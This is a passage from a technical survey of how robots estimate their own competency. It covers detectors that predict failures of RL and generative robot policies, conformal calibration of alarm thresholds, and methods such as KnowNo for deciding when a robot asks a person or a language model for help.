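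In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, Pohland and Tomlin (2024) used this map to steer a simulated rover. The rover's classifier had been trained on lunar terrain without people or equipment, and the test scenes added astronauts, ladders and a habitat. At each step, the planner samples 128 possible six-second paths, projects them onto the map, and rejects any path on which the rover would touch an area scoring below 0.8. From the remaining paths, it picks the one that brings the rover closest to its goal at a suitable angle. If no path remains, the rover backs up and turns away.

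The experiments covered six planners in five scenarios, with ten runs of each scenario. The table shows four of the planners. A run counts as a success if the rover reaches its goal in time, even if it hits something on the way. The last two columns are averages of the per-scenario results.

| Planner | Success, summary | Collisions, summary | Success, average of scenarios | Collisions, average of scenarios |
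|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competency information | 62% | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| Whole-image score only; backs up and turns | 10% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Regional map only; chooses among paths | 88% | 8% | 92% | 16% |
| Both; chooses among paths | 100% | 4% | 92% | 14% |

The summary should match the separate results, but it does so only for the two planners without a map. Pohland and Tomlin do not explain the difference. The reported success rate of 100% and collision rate of 4% are therefore uncertain for the planner that uses both kinds of score, but it collided far less often than the baseline in both sets of figures.

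The baseline is also weak, because it ranks paths only by their distance and angle to the goal and ignores obstacles. The experiment shows that a competency map can keep a rover away from objects it has never seen, but a comparison with an ordinary obstacle detector would have been a stronger test. Some collisions remained because the rover had a narrow field of view and no memory of obstacles it had just passed.

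A planner can fail by being too cautious. In one scenario, the rover had to drive up to the habitat. The baseline arrived without a collision in all ten runs, but the planner that used only the whole-image score ran out of time in all ten. An unfamiliar building in view was probably enough to lower the score, even though the ground in front of it was clear.

### Comparing a traffic scene with the training data

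Engineers can also describe familiarity in terms that people understand. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Did I Learn?* for a neural network that plans a car's trajectory. They turned each moment of driving into a *knowledge graph*, a network of labelled objects and relations. The objects are lane segments, crossings and other road users, and the relations show, for example, which lane a pedestrian is on.

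A program searches each graph for nine patterns, such as a straight road, an intersection ahead, a roundabout or a vehicle close behind. Several patterns can occur together, and their combination defines the type of scene. The program then counts how many scenes of the same type the training data contain:

coverage = min(n, number of matching scenes)/n

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity).

Here n is the number of examples the engineers consider sufficient. Complexity, also between 0 and 1, is the average of three scores: one for the variety of objects in the scene, one for obstacles such as traffic cones, and one for the speed and closeness of other road users. If n is 2,000 and the training data contain 500 matching scenes, coverage is 0.25. With a complexity of 0.2, the competence score is 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2.

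Braat and colleagues trained the planner on data from Singapore and tested it on data from Boston. Higher competence scores went with smaller errors, as they had hoped, but the correlations with four measures of error were only between −0.087 and −0.103. The score therefore accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. Predictions with middling scores were more likely to end over two metres off target than those with the lowest scores.

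In one scene with low competence, the planner correctly predicted that the car would stay still behind the vehicle ahead. Braat and colleagues accept that a network can give the right answer in an unseen situation, and that their patterns may leave out factors that affect performance. One such factor may be the side of the road cars drive on, which is the left in Singapore and the right in Boston. None of the nine patterns records this, so a straight road in Boston counts as well covered.

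The score explains only 1% of the error, which is too little to decide when a driver should take over. The description is more useful for examining a dataset. It shows that the Singapore data contain 116,838 scenes on a straight road and only 287 on a roundabout. An engineer can see from this what to record next, more directly than from a reconstruction error.

### Detectors for deep RL policies

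A deep RL policy's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier has no influence on the next image it receives. If a car brakes slightly too late on ice, it ends up in a position it never reached in training, where its next action may be worse. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) argue in *OOD-RL-Bench* that detectors for such policies therefore have to handle changes over time and the effects of actions, as well as strange observations.

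*Dropout sampling* estimates how uncertain the policy's network is about a given observation. Engineers often train networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. In dropout sampling, they leave dropout on after training and run the same observation through the network many times. For example, three runs might give the action "brake" values of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 for one observation, and 2, 5 and 8 for another. The average is 5 in both cases, but the wider spread for the second observation is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

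*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) identifies Sedlmeier and colleagues' detector as the first practical one for reinforcement learning. It scored each state by the epistemic uncertainty of the agent's actions and was tested in a simple grid world. Dropout sampling is one way to estimate this uncertainty, but its results on images are uneven. In Pohland and Tomlin's comparison, its area under the curve for separating correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones was 0.80 for lunar images and 0.62 for park images. On familiar park images, it was worse than guessing at separating correct answers from errors (0.41). These tests used classifiers, so the figures are only a rough guide to how the method would work with a policy.

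Another type of detector compares what happened with what should have happened. Engineers train a model of the environment's dynamics on normal runs. At each step, the model predicts the next state from the present state and action, and the detector measures the error. The *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses several such models and draws several predictions from each. In the benchmark of Mittag and colleagues, its score is the squared distance from the observed next state to the nearest prediction:

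score = min ‖observed next state − predicted next state‖².

If the models predict speeds of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 m/s and the robot moves at 2.9 m/s, the score is the squared difference from the closest prediction, (2.9 − 2.3)² = 0.36. The alarm threshold is the highest score on normal runs that the models did not train on. This keeps false alarms rare, but a single unusual event in those runs can raise the threshold so much that the alarm misses real problems.

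### Changed appearance, changed physics and a changed goal

The useful detector depends on what has changed. Aljaafari and colleagues report that Nasvytis and colleagues distinguished in 2024 between *sensory* anomalies, which affect only the observations, and *semantic* anomalies, which alter the environment's dynamics. A changed goal affects neither the observations nor the dynamics, so it needs separate treatment.

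| Change | Example for the delivery truck | Dropout sampling | Dynamics prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Dirt on the camera | Can notice it, if the network's outputs vary more on the new images | Can notice it, if observations no longer follow from earlier ones |
| Physics | Ice on a road that looks dry | Misses it until the truck reaches unfamiliar states | Can notice it as soon as the truck skids |
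| Goal | The owner now wants the lowest fuel use | Misses it | Misses it |

The entries follow from what each detector measures. Dropout sampling uses only the current observation, so it cannot detect an icy road that looks dry. Ensemble disagreement has the same limitation because it compares predictions with each other and not with what happened. Prediction error includes the result of the action, so it can reveal the ice. None of the three detects a change in the goal alone, because the truck's observations and the effects of its actions still match training, and it performs the old task as well as before.

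A detector could notice a changed goal if it had access to rewards that reflected the new goal. One of the detectors in Mittag and colleagues' benchmark, the *cumulative sum*, can monitor errors in predicted reward. It adds up deviations from normal over time:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k),

where eₜ is the latest error, ν is the normal average and k is an allowance for noise. If ν is 1, k is 0.5 and the errors rise to 2, the sum grows by 0.5 per step and reaches an alarm limit of 5 after ten steps. The method therefore suits lasting changes better than brief ones. Many robots receive no reward after training, however, so a person would have to tell the robot or its operators about the new goal.

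### What the benchmarks found

Two recent studies compare detectors on complete runs. The detector DEEDEE uses no dynamics model. It calculates two numbers for each quantity the robot observes: the average over the last few steps and the similarity of the latest value to the earlier ones. An earlier detector, DEXTER, calculated 794 numbers per quantity. A program trained on normal runs then scores how unusual DEEDEE's two numbers are. Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than strong competitors and needed about 600 times less computation.

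They conclude that many kinds of anomaly leave similar, simple traces in a run. The standard tests may also consist mostly of anomalies that are easy to detect. Earlier benchmarks used changes such as sensor noise, sensor shutdown, wind and altered gravity, many of which will shift an average.

OOD-RL-Bench (July 2026) reports less encouraging results. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine types of anomaly, using one deep RL policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several detectors identified disturbed observations and sudden switches in conditions very accurately. Delayed observations and changes in how actions affect the craft were difficult to detect, even though prediction error should in principle be well suited to detecting the latter.

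Delays are probably hard to detect because each delayed observation is normal except that it arrives late. Mittag and colleagues compared scores from disturbed runs with scores from normal runs at the same time step. Otherwise, a detector that only reacted to the approaching landing could seem to work, because a craft behaves differently near the ground than high up. The study tested only one policy on one simulated task, so the ranking of the detectors may not carry over to other robots.

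### Unfamiliar is not the same as incapable

All of these detectors estimate whether a situation resembles the training data, while a supervisor wants to know whether the robot will succeed. The rover experiments include both successes and failures in situations that resemble the training data, and both in situations that don't.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The classifier recognises a type of terrain from its training | The classifier confuses two types of terrain from its training |
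| Unfamiliar | The baseline reaches the new habitat in all ten runs without a collision | The baseline collides in 19 of 20 runs around the new ladders |

An alarm for unfamiliar situations is useful when the robot would fail at an unfamiliar task (bottom right cell) and needless when it would succeed at one (bottom left). The alarm does not sound when the robot fails at a familiar task (top right). How much this matters depends on the number of cases in each cell. Suppose a robot attempts 900 familiar tasks with a success rate of 95% and 100 unfamiliar ones with a success rate of 60%. It fails at 45 familiar tasks and 40 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar tasks would catch 40 of the 85 failures, but it would also stop 60 tasks that the robot could have done.

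A better detector could not change these numbers, since this one already sorts every task correctly. The robot also needs records of how its tasks turned out, from which a failure predictor like that of Daftry and colleagues can learn which familiar situations are difficult. The robot has no such records yet for unfamiliar situations. Pohland and Tomlin suggest that a robot should sometimes explore unfamiliar places cautiously, because a planner that always avoids them never collects the data that would show whether it can cope there.

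## Predicting the failures of generative robot policies (2024–2026)

Many of the robot arms that now fold towels or stack blocks use a *generative policy*, which samples its movements from a learned distribution. A *diffusion policy* starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until a short sequence of movements remains. *Flow matching* works in a similar way but is usually faster. Vision-language-action (VLA) policies such as OpenVLA build on a large model pretrained on images and text. Some output movements as tokens, the way a language model outputs words, and others use diffusion or flow matching for the last stage.

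Most of these policies plan several movements at a time. A policy might plan 16 movements, and the robot carries out the first eight before the policy plans again from new camera images. The same image can lead to very different plans, because some human demonstrators go around an obstacle on the left and others on the right.

Many generative policies learn by imitating human demonstrations instead of through deep RL. Imitation needs no reward function and produces no value network, which rules out several of SRI's interestingness measures. Forecasting a whole run would require a world model that predicts how cloth, rope and loose objects behave, but video world models still predict success for runs that would fail.

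The failures also vary. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that had to put a square on a peg. In some runs the square slipped out of the gripper, early or late, and in others it ended up tilted on the peg. *SAFE* (2025) reports that VLA policies succeed in as many as 80–90% of runs on familiar tasks but only 30–60% on new ones.

Researchers have therefore concentrated on monitoring policies as they run. At each step, a failure detector estimates whether the policy will fail if it continues until the time limit. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) argues that showing what a policy can do is not enough, because in real use small errors compound and conditions vary without limit. He proposes mechanisms that operate around the policy, including such detectors.

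### Setting the alarm threshold

Four well-known detectors (Sentinel, FAIL-Detect, FIPER and SAFE) compute a score that should rise when a run goes wrong. *Conformal calibration*, which uses only successful runs, sets the alarm threshold.

Suppose engineers record 19 successful runs and note the highest score in each, its peak. They sort the peaks and set the threshold at the 18th smallest. The robot then completes another successful run under the same conditions. If nothing sets this run apart from the others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in 19th or 20th place, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/20, or 10%. For n runs and a false-alarm limit δ, the threshold is the kth smallest peak, where

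k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

This works for any distribution of scores, but the calibration runs and the later runs must come from the same pool, a condition called *exchangeability*. The 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers could have recorded. About one set in twelve gives a threshold so low that the real false-alarm rate is above 20%. A small set also limits how strict the bound can be. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest peak guarantees only that the average false-alarm rate is at most 1/11, or about 9%.

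The calibration limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures. A detector that scored every run at random would stay within the 10% limit but catch only about 10% of failures. The limit may also not hold when conditions change, since a new lamp or an unfamiliar object may raise the scores of runs that still succeed.

A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm at any point. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. The time of the alarm also matters, because an alarm at the end of a run can be accurate but too late to prevent damage.

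### Inconsistent plans and stalled tasks

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, presented Sentinel, which combines one detector for erratic movements with another for a lack of progress. The detector for erratic movements, called STAC, checks whether successive plans agree. If the policy plans 16 movements and the robot carries out eight, the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. STAC measures the difference and adds it up over the run:

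score = Σ D(old plan, new plan), for the movements that overlap.

STAC samples many plans at each step, and D is a statistical distance between the old group and the new one. Comparing only one plan from each group would be misleading, because a sound policy may sample a path on the left and then one on the right. The sum never falls, so a run's peak score is its final score, and the engineers calibrate the threshold on the final scores of successful runs.

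A robot's plans can agree with one another even when it is standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. To cover such cases, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to detect whether the robot is failing, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled robot rarely needs to be stopped urgently, unlike an erratic one, which may knock something over.

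Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model, doesn't need recorded failures. In tests with diffusion policies on simulated and real mobile robots, it caught over 97% of failures, 18% more than either detector alone. But the robot stops if either detector gives a warning, so their false alarms add up, and only STAC's false alarm rate has a conformal bound.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) later tested STAC without the vision-language model on five tasks. Its balanced accuracy averaged 68%, and its alarms came 42% of the way through the permitted time. Its accuracy was 88% when a mobile robot had to push a chair into place, but only 48% when an arm had to sort blocks, which is no better than guessing. STAC probably did badly on the sorting task because a policy that can choose among several good orders may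 change its plan even when it isn't failing.

Their tests also show a weakness in summing scores over a whole run. Failed runs usually last until the time limit, while successful ones end early. A cumulative score can therefore separate the two largely by duration, which gives good accuracy but late alarms.

### Scores learned from successful runs

FAIL-Detect, by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, also needs no recorded failures, which can take hours to collect and may not cover new kinds of failure. It learns what the robot observes during successful runs and treats large departures from those observations as warnings.

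Their preferred score, *logpZO*, uses a flow-matching model that turns each observation into a list of numbers. The researchers train the model so that observations from successful runs become random noise, with each number drawn from a standard normal distribution. The score is the sum of the squares of these numbers. If the list had only two numbers, a familiar observation would score 2 on average. An observation that became 0.5 and −1 would score 1.25, and one that became 3 and −2 would score 13.

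The threshold changes over time because some parts of a task produce higher scores than others, even in successful runs. At each moment, it equals the average score of successful runs plus a margin. Conformal calibration sets the margins so that the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run.

The researchers compared logpZO with eight other scores on simulated tasks and real robots. In one test on a real robot, a person pulled at a towel while the robot was folding it. In another, the robot had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. The scores learned from data were mostly better than those calculated directly, such as a measure of how smooth the movements are. The researchers report that FAIL-Detect found failures more accurately and sooner than STAC.

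In both real tests, the robot succeeded in some runs despite the change. An alarm triggered by a green towel would have been unnecessary in those runs. The detectors of unfamiliar situations in the previous section have the same problem.

In the five tasks of Römer and colleagues, logpZO had a balanced accuracy of 69%, about the same as STAC, and its alarms came earlier, at 35% of the permitted time. Its accuracy ranged from 55% for pushing a T-shaped block to 92% for the chair. When they used the score from a single step, as FAIL-Detect does, the detector flagged most successful runs. Summing the scores over a short recent window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed the correct ones only slightly. This comparison used a threshold without a conformal bound, so it probably understates the original version's performance.

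### Requiring two warnings

FIPER, a method by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's movements are uncertain. Requiring both is meant to avoid false alarms in unfamiliar situations that the policy can handle.

FIPER measures familiarity with *random network distillation*. One network has fixed random weights, and engineers train another to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. The two networks' outputs match on familiar observations and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones. Both networks receive the policy's internal summary of the camera images instead of the images themselves, so a change that hardly affects the policy should have little effect on the familiarity score.

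FIPER samples many movement plans from the same observation and computes their entropy. Variance would be a poor measure. Suppose four sampled plans move the arm by −10, −10, 10 and 10 cm. Their variance is 100, but the policy has only two clear options, to go left or right. Four plans that move the arm by −3, −1, 1 and 3 cm have a variance of only 5, but they show no clear option. If the program sorts the movements into narrow bins, the entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 2 bits in the second.

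The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing the chair). Römer and colleagues used 50 successful runs per simulated task for training and calibration, and 10 per real task. They then provoked failures with changes such as resizing the blocks or twisting the rope. The table gives averages over all five tasks, with the alarm time as a share of the permitted time.

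| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Calibrated band that changes over time | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Calibrated constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores are high | Separate limit at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Calibrated constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The headline result of 91% comes with false alarms on 35% of successful runs and uses the separate limits, which the conformal bound does not cover. If a score has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real chance is lower, but it still rises with the number of steps.

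Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks and fails at 20. With the separate limits, FIPER would catch about 18 failures and interrupt 28 successful runs, so about two in five alarms would be correct. With the calibrated band, it would catch about 14 failures and interrupt 13 successful runs, but its alarms would come later. The better choice depends on how much damage a missed failure does and how long it takes a person to check a false alarm.

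The false-alarm rates of 16% and 13% are also higher than the limits of 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues set. This is probably because the tests included successful runs under altered conditions, while the calibration runs came from normal conditions. Using the same runs for training and calibration may have contributed, and ten runs are too few to guarantee a rate of 1%.

FIPER was the most accurate detector in this comparison, averaging 78% balanced accuracy across the five tasks. It did far better on the chair (96%) than on sorting blocks (66%). These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each detector's window and type of threshold based on its results on the same tasks.

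### A predictor trained on failures

SAFE differs from the other detectors in learning from failures as well as successes. At each step, it takes a list of numbers from the last layer of a VLA policy, just before the policy turns them into movements. A small neural network g converts this list, e, into a number. A sigmoid function σ squeezes the number into the range from 0 to 1, and the detector adds up the results:

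sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

If four successive steps give 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is their running total, which rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 1.0 and 1.9. Training pushes the score up in failed runs and down in successful ones. People label only the final outcome of each run, not the moment it went wrong. The network trains in less than a minute and adds less than 1 millisecond per step.

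The SAFE team wanted one detector for many tasks, including tasks without any recorded runs. They tested three VLA policies (OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST) on ten long tasks from the LIBERO simulator and held three of those tasks out of training. A second simulator, SimplerEnv, provided four tasks for each of two robots, and the team held out one task per robot. On a real arm, they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three of the tasks.

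The table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling failed runs from successful ones, where guessing would give 0.5. The simulated results are averages over the policies each method applies to.

| Score | Simulated, training tasks | Simulated, new tasks | Real, training tasks | Real, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of an action token | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| STAC with one sampled plan | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
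| logpZO, adapted to use failures | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Distance to stored successes and failures | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| SAFE | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The probabilities a policy assigns to its own action tokens were almost useless for predicting failure, much as decisiveness was a poor guide to competency in SRI's experiments. Comparing the policy's internal features with stored examples predicted failure nearly as well as SAFE in several tests. This suggests that most of the predictive information is in the features and that SAFE's network adds a modest improvement.

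To judge the timing of SAFE's alarms, people watched videos of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. SAFE often raised the alarm earlier. For π₀-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved. At that point it was in effect predicting the outcome of the whole task, perhaps because it recognised tasks or starting positions that are hard for the policy. Failures that people noticed only when time ran out were probably harder to detect.

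The team calibrated the alarm on successful runs from the training tasks. On new tasks, false alarms stayed close to the chosen limit in two of the five benchmarks and exceeded it in the other three. Calibrating on familiar tasks evidently does not reliably limit false alarms on new ones.

### Familiar behaviour can still fail

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, from human ratings to formal proofs. They find that the methods that need the fewest resources and are quickest to use generally provide the weakest evidence about the task. Detectors that use the policy's own signals are among those that need the fewest resources. Wan, Yue and colleagues mainly object that these detectors' scores measure how reliable or familiar a behaviour appears from the policy's signals, not whether the task succeeded.

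Suppose a robot has to put a mug in the left of two familiar bowls but puts it in the one on the right. The images look normal and the movements are steady, so STAC, logpZO and FIPER could all give low scores. To help catch such failures, Sentinel adds a vision-language model that judges progress from outside the policy. But these models also make mistakes. Wan and colleagues cite a test in which a leading multimodal model counted a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success.

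The objection applies less directly to SAFE, which learned from actual outcomes. In some simulated runs on new tasks, the gripper missed an object and the policy carried on with the placing movement anyway. SAFE raised an alarm, so the policy's features contained signs of failure even though the policy did not correct its movements. But SAFE can use only the information in those features, so if they do not distinguish the left bowl from the right one, training on outcomes will not help.

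The strongest evidence that these signs carry over to new tasks comes from SimplerEnv, where SAFE scored 0.85 on unseen tasks. Each robot had only one new task there, so the detector had to distinguish successful runs from failed ones within the same task and could not raise its score by recognising which tasks were harder.

The LIBERO results are less convincing because failures there often look alike. When π₀-FAST fails in LIBERO, the arm usually moves unstably and ends up in an odd position outside the camera's view. OpenVLA tends to freeze or shake. A detector trained on these patterns in seven tasks can recognise them in three others without having learned anything general about success. Failures on the real arm were more diverse, and SAFE's score fell from 0.87 on training tasks to 0.64 on new ones.

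That drop is large in practice. If the scores of successful and failed runs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold with 10% false alarms catches about 62% of failures at 0.87 but only about 22% at 0.64. Features carry over somewhat to new tasks, but on the real robot they do so too weakly for a supervisor to rely on the absence of an alarm. SAFE still did better than the other detectors in the same test, and recorded failures from the new task would probably improve it.

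Some newer detectors use predicted consequences as well as the policy's signals. Foresight, which Wan and colleagues include in their survey, uses a world model to predict the effects of the policy's chosen movements and trains a failure detector on those predictions. This makes the score more closely related to the task's outcome, but it also makes the detector depend on the world model's accuracy.

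### Policies trained by deep RL

The papers on Sentinel, FAIL-Detect, FIPER and SAFE tested policies trained by imitation. Römer and colleagues list reinforcement learning with generative policies as future work. Whether engineers could apply a detector unchanged depends more on what the policy outputs than on how it was trained. Many deep RL policies choose one movement at a time. The table shows what each detector would need to work with such a policy, assuming engineers collect new runs and recalibrate it.

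| Detector | What it needs | With one movement at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's STAC | Plans that overlap in time | Cannot run |
| Sentinel's vision-language model | Video and a description of the task | Works unchanged |
| FAIL-Detect with logpZO | Observations from successful runs | Works unchanged |
| FIPER | Observations and several sampled movements | Works if the policy samples its movements |
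| SAFE | Internal features, recorded successes and failures | Works with a newly trained predictor |

These entries are inferred from the methods' designs, not from tests. STAC's limitation has already appeared in practice, since the SAFE team could not run it on OpenVLA, which plans only one movement at a time. FIPER might run on such a policy but be less informative, because uncertain movements can be harmless, as they were for SRI's one-legged robot in mid-air. Calibrating on successful runs would account for this if the harmless uncertainty came at predictable times. Random network distillation should be easier to transfer, because researchers originally developed it to help reinforcement learning agents explore.

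VLA policies trained further with reinforcement learning are the most promising case, because those that plan several movements at a time can use all four detectors. Wan and colleagues describe SimpleVLA-RL, which trains a VLA policy in a simulator with success or failure as its only reward. This training labels every run automatically, so it would produce the successes and failures that SAFE needs with little extra work. But it also changes the policy's features, so engineers would have to retrain and recalibrate SAFE on runs of the finished policy.

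## Handing over, asking for help and learning from predicted failure (2023–2026)

A low predicted chance of success or an alarm helps only if there is a better option than carrying on. The robot can decline the task, slow down, ask a person, pass control to another system, or train on the part it does badly. The robot or its supervisor has to weigh the drawbacks of each option against the failures it prevents.

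### When asking pays

Suppose a failure carries a penalty of 10, a request for help carries a penalty of 1, and help always succeeds. If the robot would fail with probability p, carrying on has an expected penalty of 10p, so asking is better when p is above 10%. The same comparison works for the other options, here with invented penalties and effects.

| Option | Assumed cost and effect | Better than carrying on when p is above |
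|---|---|---|
| Decline | Loses a task worth 3 | 30% |
| Slow down | Costs 0.25 in time and halves the risk | 5% |
| Ask a person | Costs 1 and always prevents failure | 10% |
| Pass control to another system | Costs 1, and the other system fails in 10% of runs | 20% |
| Train on the weak spot | Costs 100 and halves the risk in the next 100 runs | 20% |

The threshold for asking also depends on how reliable the helper is. If a person's help fails in 5% of cases, the expected cost of asking is 1.5, and the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. The competence-aware systems of 2020 compared costs in a similar way, but they learned how often a person would step in rather than how often the robot would fail.

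Miscalibration changes when a robot asks for help. A robot that reports half its true probability of failure will not ask until the true probability exceeds 20%. If the true probability is 15%, it reports 7.5% and carries on, with an expected loss of 1.5 instead of the loss of 1 from asking. A robot that reports double the true probability starts asking at 5%, so at 6% it accepts a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.6. Miscalibration is harmless when the reported and true probabilities are on the same side of the 10% threshold. For example, a robot that reports 40% instead of 80% still asks.

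An engineer who knows that a robot always reports half the true probability can lower the threshold to 5%, but real errors are rarely so regular. Many failure detectors also produce scores that are not probabilities, so engineers cannot apply the rule to them directly.

### KnowNo: asking when more than one option remains

Some robots use a large language model to plan in words and a separate program to carry out each step. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo, a rule for deciding when such a planner should ask for help. In their example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. A planner that confidently picks the metal bowl could start a fire.

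KnowNo works in four steps:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers its own multiple-choice question, and the program reads off the probability of each letter. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on their length.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
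4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold using scenarios where people have marked the right option. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35. Both exceed the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the probabilities might be 0.92 and 0.03, and the robot would go ahead without asking.

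The user chooses a success rate, such as 85%, and the method guarantees at least that rate on new scenarios of the same kind. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and made the threshold strict enough for the guarantee to hold for 99% of the calibration sets they could have drawn. For plans with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest probability the model gave to a right option anywhere in the sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

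Ren and colleagues report that, in simulation and on real robots, KnowNo met the chosen success rates with 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. It therefore covers misunderstandings but not physical failures, such as a bowl slipping out of the gripper.

KnowNo also does not weigh the consequences of acting against those of asking for help. Suppose one option has a probability of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each. At a threshold of 0.15, only the first remains and the robot acts on it, despite an estimated 40% chance of being wrong. If two options have probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16, both remain and the robot asks for help, even if a mistake would hardly matter. The success rate holds on average, but individual decisions can be poor.

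Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions robots ask or to apply the idea more directly to their movements. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes three successors. One improves the language model's reasoning before calibration, another extends the method to several robots, and the third fine-tunes the model so that fewer options remain. The paper's own method sets the threshold at which a VLA policy asks an expert for help. It judges each threshold by whether complete runs succeed, because one doubtful movement can affect everything after it. *INSIGHT* (2025) also addresses when VLA policies should ask for help.

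*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) studies a robot that has to find the object a person means. One version of its planner weighs the information it would gain by asking a question or moving against the cost of doing so. The paper compares this planner with a KnowNo-style policy, which requires a person to choose the acceptable risk.

### A deep RL agent that consults a language model

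A deep RL agent can ask a language model for help instead of a person. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) presents ASK (Adaptive Safety through Knowledge), in which the agent estimates its uncertainty at every step by running its policy network 100 times with dropout. If the total of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the program describes the situation to a language model, which can confirm the agent's choice or replace it.

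The test environment is FrozenLake, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. In this version, moves are deterministic. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, so its average reward equals its success rate. The language model receives the positions of the agent and the goal, the types of the squares up to two steps away in each direction, and the agent's suggested move. The group tested seven versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

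On new 8×8 maps, the size the agent had trained on, the agent alone had an average reward of 0.79, and ASK did not improve on this with any language model. ASK consulted the smallest model on 59% of steps, but the model almost never changed the move, so by the cost rule those requests were wasted. The model with 3 billion parameters overrode the agent more often, and the reward fell to 0.71.

The group then moved agents trained on 8×8 maps to smaller ones, where they failed almost completely without help.

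| Map | Agent alone | With the 14-billion model | With the 32-billion model | With the 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

In all these tests, the agent consulted the language model at every step, so the impressive reward of 0.95 does not show that the uncertainty estimate picked the right moments to ask. A rule of "always ask" would have given the same result.

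Monteiro and colleagues argue that the combination matters because language models alone almost never succeeded on the test maps. But those models alone had success rates of 0.6 to 0.8 on the evaluation maps, and the difference is hard to explain because they had trained on neither set. The thresholds are also puzzling, because with the 32-billion-parameter model the agent never asked on the 7×7 evaluation maps and always asked on the 7×7 test maps, although both sets consist of similar grids.

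FrozenLake can show that a capable adviser can rescue an agent that has become useless. It is weak evidence about robots, which have no exact list of nearby hazards and cannot always wait for an answer. A better test would mix familiar and unfamiliar situations in one run, so that the agent could benefit from asking selectively.

### EqC: an alarm from the way the policy refines its actions

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EQC*, tested selective requests for help on real robots and used that help as training data. Their method, Equilibrium Energy Control (EqC), gives every planned sequence of movements a number called its energy, which is higher for better plans. The policy starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the plan in the direction that raises the energy fastest.

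Training determines how much the energy should rise along the way. For a demonstrated plan a, a starting noise ε and a point x that lies a fraction t of the way between them, the training objective implies

E(a) − E(x) = ‖a − ε‖² · C(t),

where C is a fixed function that falls to zero as the plan nears completion. During a task, the program uses the finished plan in place of a. It divides the remaining rise in energy by the squared distance and compares the result with C at each step of the refinement. The alarm score is the average difference.

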